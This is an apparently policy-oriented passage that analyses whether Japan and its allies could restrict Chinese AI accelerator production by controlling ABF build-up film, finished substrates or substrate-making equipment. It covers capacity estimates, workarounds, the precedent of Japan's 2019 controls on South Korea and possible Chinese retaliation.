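Compute dies look less scarce. Each of these accelerators has two, so Huawei needs three million good ones. *The Full Picture of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives a range for the share of dies that work on SMIC's newest process, with 30% at the low end. At that yield and the die sizes Epoch AI reports, Huawei would need about 7,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026. Even at a 10% yield, Huawei would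 need little more than a third of that capacity.

Other estimates of die supply are lower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die accelerators. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of wafer production to the finished package, versus three for similar chips at TSMC. Huawei therefore can't quickly replace a bad batch.

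Cambricon may have a worse shortage of dies than Huawei. It aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, and Tom's Hardware names SMIC's wafers and HBM as obstacles. TrendForce warned in December 2025 that competition for SMIC's production lines could sharply limit Cambricon's growth.

Substrates could matter more from 2028. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM between Nvidia and Huawei to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei also plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both would need larger substrates.

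### How much film accelerators would need

If Huawei makes 1.5 million accelerators and Cambricon reaches its target, China will need about two million accelerator substrates a year. If they are all as large as Blackwell's and have 14 layers, and half of those made fail inspection, making them would use about 350,000 square metres of film a year.

The three largest mainland makers bought roughly 1.4 to 1.8 million square metres of film in 2025, judging by their estimated spending and the price Leading paid. Accelerators would need about a fifth to a quarter of that, even with such a poor yield and no imported substrates. A 30% cut like the one James reported would leave about three times what accelerators need, provided the factories had suitable grades and gave them priority.

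Governments could restrict supply in at least four ways. The times in the table are rough estimates of when accelerator output might begin to fall if no other limit applied.

| Control | Governments needed | Time to first effect | Easiest way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on film to all of China | Japan, with Taiwan and South Korea to stop resale | 9–12 months | Import finished substrates |
| Licence for film used in advanced accelerators | Japan | Over a year, if any | Conceal which products use the film |
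| Ban on finished high-end substrates | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the EU, and other countries with plants | A few months for designers who import | Buy from mainland factories |
| Controls on substrate-making machines | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others | Two years or more | Use existing machines and Chinese ones |

### A ban on film to all of China

Japan could stop nearly all direct deliveries of build-up film to China, but it would have to ban exports of all such film, not just Ajinomoto's. Leading substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan already use a rival film from Sekisui Chemical, according to GII Research. For the ban to work, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to stop their substrate makers from reselling the film.

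Mainland factories would run out of usable film within about half a year, but they could make accelerator substrates for longer by giving up other products. A factory that uses a quarter of its film for accelerators could stretch a two-month stock to eight months by making only accelerator substrates. OSATs would also have some finished substrates on hand.

At least three quarters of the blocked film would otherwise have gone into other products, such as substrates for PCs, cars and network equipment. The three largest mainland makers supplied about 8% of the world's FCBGA substrates by value in 2025. Losing that supply would hurt foreign chip companies too, since some of it goes to them and factories elsewhere have little spare capacity.

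Some US commentators might see harm to ordinary Chinese chips as an advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has questioned whether the United States and its allies should help China gain a foothold even in older kinds of chips, because it worries that China could come to control the supply of cheap, essential ones. A film ban would instead mostly affect processors and network chips, many of them designed abroad.

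If a ban on film covered foreign-owned plants, the owners of the three largest would lose most of their mainland FCBGA business. Exempting those plants would avoid this, but the factories best able to make accelerator substrates would still get film. The ban would then mainly affect Shennan, Fastprint and Access, which are less likely to be important suppliers of those substrates.

Smuggling the film is feasible because accelerators need little of it, and a buyer could pay ten times the normal price without adding much to the cost of each accelerator. But the film spoils, so smugglers would have to keep delivering it, and the factory would get no help from Ajinomoto when a batch behaved differently.

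A film ban also wouldn't stop Chinese designers from buying finished substrates abroad, though existing US and Taiwanese restrictions would make that harder for Huawei than for designers no government has listed. To affect all Chinese designers, governments would need to restrict both film and finished substrates.

### A licence for film used in advanced accelerators

A control on film for advanced accelerators would spare most ordinary chips and let foreign-owned plants keep running. Japan would have to add film to its control list and define an advanced accelerator, perhaps by computing power. Exporters would then need a licence if they knew a factory would use the film for such a chip.

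The factory decides which product each roll goes into, so METI would depend on the factory's records. Inspectors could compare film deliveries with the number of panels and layers made, but the factory could hide diverted film by overstating its scrap. At its early-2026 rate, Leading uses about 590,000 square metres of film a year. Overstating its scrap rate by ten percentage points would hide enough film for more than 300,000 Blackwell-size substrates, again assuming a 50% yield. There is no evidence that Leading has done this.

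Japan could instead require a licence for every roll of the grades with the lowest signal loss. Customs officials could enforce this by testing a film's loss tangent, without having to predict how the film will be used. But servers and network switches need those grades too, and some accelerators could use older grades.

A licence could be useful if Japan refused film to a few factories it knew were supplying Huawei. Orders might then move to other plants. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar point about chipmaking machines in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). He argues that lists of named companies can't keep pace with China's factory building and complicated corporate structures.

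### A ban on finished high-end substrates

Finished substrates are easier to police than film because each fits only one chip design. A government could, for example, restrict substrates with more than 12 layers that measure more than 50 millimetres on a side, but this would also cover substrates for large server processors and switches.

A substrate ban would need more governments to take part than a film ban. Ibiden is Japanese, Unimicron is Taiwanese, and AT&S has a plant in Malaysia. Song (2026) reports in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* that Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes high-end FCBGA substrates in South Korea and Vietnam. If one country stayed out, its factories could take over some of the lost orders, though they have little spare capacity.

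A designer that imports its substrates could run short within months. Leading and Qunce might be able to replace many of those imports, because they already make large FCBGA substrates in volume. Two million Blackwell-size substrates at a 50% yield would take about 670,000 build-up passes, or 60% of a year's output at Leading's early-2026 rate. Qualification would be a bigger problem than capacity for a factory that had never made the designer's substrate.

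The ban would therefore probably benefit the foreign-owned factories in China, unless the United States applied its foreign direct product rules to their sales within China or the owners' governments passed new laws.

Any cutoff would need to exempt foreign chips packaged in China, or Tongfu could lose the substrates for the AMD processors it packages. Withholding substrates might interrupt Tongfu's work, but it wouldn't remove the company's packaging know-how. Wilcox (2026) reports in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* that Tongfu has held a permanent, royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology since 2016 and can use it for any customer.

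### Controls on substrate-making machines

Controls on machines would mainly slow new plants, such as Leading's second one in Shenzhen. They would have little effect on supplies for ordinary chips unless governments also restricted spare parts and service. Foreign owners would have to build more of their new capacity outside China, even if they mainly made supplies for ordinary chips.

This fits the view of the US think tank ITIF (2025), which prefers allied controls on chipmaking equipment to blanket bans on chips. ITIF writes, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It also warns that equipment controls are costly for the companies that sell the machines.

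The principle is less convincing for substrates. McGuire's case for controlling chipmaking machines rests partly on how hard they are to copy, and a machine that draws 9-micrometre lines is far easier to build than one that makes advanced chips. Circuit-board factories also use similar drills, laminators and plating lines, so officials would struggle to restrict substrate equipment without also restricting much ordinary circuit-board equipment.

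Japan's 2023 controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment suggest that Chinese companies would respond to a cutoff by looking for domestic suppliers. The Star's *Chinese manufacturers brace for the impact of Japan’s semiconductor export curbs* (2023) describes companies doing this before the rules took effect. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) say China's several hundred older lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and they want tighter limits on buying and upgrading such machines. Similar limits on substrate-making equipment would have to start before mainland makers finished equipping their new plants.

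### The arguments over a film ban

*China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* (Li, 2026) calls the film the latest pressure point in China's effort to become self-reliant in chips. But no prominent advocate seems to have made a detailed public case for banning its sale to China. The closest arguments concern chipmaking machines, and applying them to film is an inference.

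McGuire considers chipmaking machines suitable for controls because a few US and allied companies dominate the industry and China is far behind. Build-up film meets the first condition even better, since Ajinomoto alone supplies about 95% of it, while five companies hold 80–85% of the market for chipmaking machines. McGuire also warns that allied suppliers have replaced some US sales to advanced Chinese factories, which is a reason to include Sekisui in any controls on film from the start.

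Accelerators need so little film that China could stockpile or divert it, which would weaken a licensing requirement or a partial cut more than a complete ban. A stockpile would delay the effect of a ban, but a factory couldn't count on film several years old. Smugglers would also find it harder to supply dozens of factories than one or two.

Slow qualification is another argument for a ban, since a mainland factory couldn't switch to Wazam's film immediately. But part of the delay comes from customers' caution, and a chip designer with no other source could accept a film after fewer tests, though it might lose some finished accelerators as a result.

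Those losses would be especially harmful while HBM is scarce, because a substrate that fails after assembly can ruin the memory attached to it. If an untested film were bad enough to spoil 10% of the packages for the 750,000 Ascends that use HBM, Huawei would lose 75,000 accelerators. A ban could have a much larger effect only if Chinese films failed far more often or weren't ready at all.

The strongest argument for a ban is that China has no proven high-end substitute, but that may change. Nobody outside the companies knows how Wazam's film performs on a large accelerator substrate. China could face a gap of a year or two if the film needs a new resin or hardener, but the gap could be much shorter if it needs only orders and process tuning.

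A ban would also give Chinese film makers the customers they now lack. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld, a law student at New York University, says US chip controls in general give the Chinese government and Chinese companies more reason to invest in domestic technology, while hurting US firms. The argument is stronger for film, because Chinese film makers can easily add capacity but still need a substrate maker to use their film in volume.

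Ajinomoto seems to share this worry. It rejected calls for aggressive price rises because it was concerned about how long its monopoly would last, according to 이 (2026), in *아지노모토 ②버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*, a South Korean article on the company. A ban would give Chinese customers a much stronger reason to switch than higher prices would.

A ban in 2026 would probably lose Ajinomoto part of its future market while reducing accelerator output only a little. A ban around 2028 could have a larger effect, because HBM should be less scarce and packages larger, but Chinese films may have qualified by then. A government that wants a ban to have the strongest effect in a crisis has a reason to keep allowing film sales now, because regular deliveries give mainland makers less reason to switch.

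### Building accelerators with less or poorer film

A Chinese designer could use an older film and run the accelerator's links more slowly. With Ajinomoto's old GX-13 grade, a 224-gigabit link run at half speed has an insulation loss of about 0.85 decibels per centimetre, not much more than with the low-loss GZ-41 at full speed. Twice as many lines at half the speed could therefore carry the same amount of data with fairly similar losses, if the substrate had room for them.

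The designer could also save the low-loss film for the layers that carry the fastest signals and use a Chinese film next to power layers. This reduces the need for low-loss film, but the mixed stack may bend if the two films don't expand and shrink similarly.

Substrate makers could also use prepreg instead of film. Its glass cloth makes holes harder to drill cleanly, and lines usually have to be wider. Two 9/12 μm lines fit between neighbouring pads 70 μm apart, but only one 20/20 μm line does, so a substrate with the wider lines needs about twice as many signal layers. Mainland companies already make prepreg, but substrate makers import much of the high-grade material from Japan.

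Using fewer layers would save film but weaken power delivery. Reducing a substrate with a two-layer core from 14 layers to ten cuts the number of build-up passes from six to four. An accelerator drawing 1,250 amperes through copper with a resistance of 20 microhms wastes about 31 watts. Removing half of that copper would double the waste and make the voltage sag more when the chip suddenly needed more power.

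Huawei has moved to smaller compute dies. The Ascend 950's two dies total about 800 square millimetres, compared with 1,330 for the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks yield at SMIC is the likely reason. Smaller dies can fit on a smaller substrate, but the 950PR's memory may offset this. Its memory modules appear to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. If their signals run through the substrate instead of an interposer, the 950PR needs more substrate wiring than its die size suggests.

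Designers could also split a two-die accelerator into two single-die packages. This would save little film, because two Hopper-size substrates have about the same total area as one Blackwell-size substrate, but each would be easier to make and less likely to warp. The dies would have to exchange data across the circuit board, which is slower and uses more power than doing so within one package. Huawei has experience with this kind of compromise, since it already connects 384 Ascend chips in one system to make up for weak individual chips.

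Glass cores help with flatness, but they don't remove the need for film, because the fine wiring still needs insulating layers on both sides of the core. I-Connect007 (2026) reports that PCBAIR in Shenzhen started pilot production of eight-layer glass-core boards in December 2025, with AI accelerators as one intended use. A pilot line for boards is still some way from volume production of FCBGA substrates.

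CoWoP (chip-on-wafer-on-platform) would remove the package substrate. The maker mounts the dies on an interposer as usual, then attaches the interposer directly to a reinforced circuit board. The board must provide the fine pads and wiring that the substrate normally would, and stay flat over a much larger area. A failed joint could spoil an expensive board.

WUS Printed Circuit plans to invest up to $300 million in a Jiangsu project that includes CoWoP, according to I-Connect007. The project covers research, pilot production and later commercial use, so it would not quickly offset a substrate ban. CoWoP could eventually reduce demand for large FCBGA substrates, but the board's fine outer layers might still need a build-up film. A resin-coated copper film such as Wazam's CBF-RCC might suit those layers, because the process WUS plans to use typically starts with thin copper foil.

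Most of these options make an accelerator slower or less efficient but don't prevent its production. Huawei can accept that more easily than Nvidia because export controls limit what Huawei's Chinese customers can buy instead.

### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate export licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, certain photoresists and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride for cleaning and etching, and photoresist for patterning. Fluorinated polyimide is used in displays. Exports could continue under licence, so the measure resembles the film licence more than a complete cutoff.

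Japanese customs recorded no exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix is known to have lost significant chip production, since both had stocks and found other sources.

At the time, some experts expected substitution to be slow. Taipei Times (2019) reported that a South Korean supplier was still building a plant to match the purity of Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Citigroup analyst Atsushi Ikeda thought newcomers would struggle to compete with Japanese companies that had decades of experience, and the photoresist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo said a new resist could take up to two years to develop.

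They were partly right. South Korean companies increased production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride within about a year, but Japan remained the main source of photoresist. Japan approved some photoresist shipments as early as August 2019, and South Korea also bought from a Japanese-backed plant in Belgium. Korean chipmakers therefore never had to replace all their Japanese photoresist, so we don't know how quickly they could have done it.

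Build-up film is more like photoresist than hydrogen fluoride, because a customer has to tune its production line to a particular film or resist, whereas a supplier can prove the purity of hydrogen fluoride by measuring it. The South Korean case therefore suggests that replacing film would take longer than replacing hydrogen fluoride, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody grants licences. China also starts with weaker alternatives in film than South Korea had in hydrogen fluoride.

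The controls hurt Japanese suppliers. In the quarter after they began, operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a leading producer of hydrogen fluoride, fell by almost 90% from a year earlier. When Japan lifted the special licence requirements in March 2023, much of the lost business didn't return. Ajinomoto might recover faster at first because film is in demand elsewhere, but other substrate factories could use the extra film only if they had spare capacity. Song reports that Ajinomoto's own lines are nearly full and that it is prioritising AI and other high-end products.

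### How China could retaliate

Japan would have to weigh a small film trade against its much larger exposure to China. Japan exported about ¥820 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, according to Hamamoto. That is around 100 times what the three largest mainland substrate makers spent on film in 2025.

China was already putting pressure on Japanese companies in 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan angered Beijing the previous November. Hamamoto reports that on 24 February China put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list. It added 20 more to the control list on 29 June. Entities on the control list cannot receive exports of Chinese goods that have both civilian and military uses, while those on the watch list face stricter checks.

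Putting Ajinomoto on such a list might not hurt its film business much, because resin and ordinary silica are not obvious dual-use goods. Beijing could do more harm to Japanese carmakers and machinery makers, which depend on rare-earth magnets, and to Japanese chipmakers, which need chemicals made from Chinese metals.

For example, China's tungsten export controls could affect chipmaking far beyond Japan. Ma reports in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* that two large Japanese chemical makers could stop producing tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used to form metal connections in chips. Its price had more than tripled in a year, partly because of the controls. A shortage could hurt chipmakers in countries whose support Japan would need for a film ban.

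Beijing has also shown that it will accept some cost to its own chip industry. On 8 September it began requiring importers to pay deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to form thin layers on chips, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). China calls the deposits a provisional anti-dumping measure. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure form of the chemical, so Chinese chipmakers may pay more or have to test another supplier.

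Rare-earth controls could reach further. CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) describes the controls China announced in October 2025 as its strictest yet on rare earths and magnets. They also covered some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended the controls the next month during a truce with the United States, but it could impose similar ones on Japan.

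A prolonged Japanese ban on film exports would encourage China to replace the film, just as prolonged Chinese controls on rare earths would encourage Japan to replace Chinese supplies. China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for two months in 2010, as DW recounts, and Japanese companies then looked for other sources.

The United States could reduce Japan's risk by sharing the costs. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven burden its controls put on allies. In 2023, some officials and business leaders in Tokyo worried that restricting chipmaking equipment would provoke Beijing. Paying Ajinomoto for lost film sales would be cheap, but compensating Japanese manufacturers for a long rare-earth cutoff could cost far more than the world market for the film is worth.
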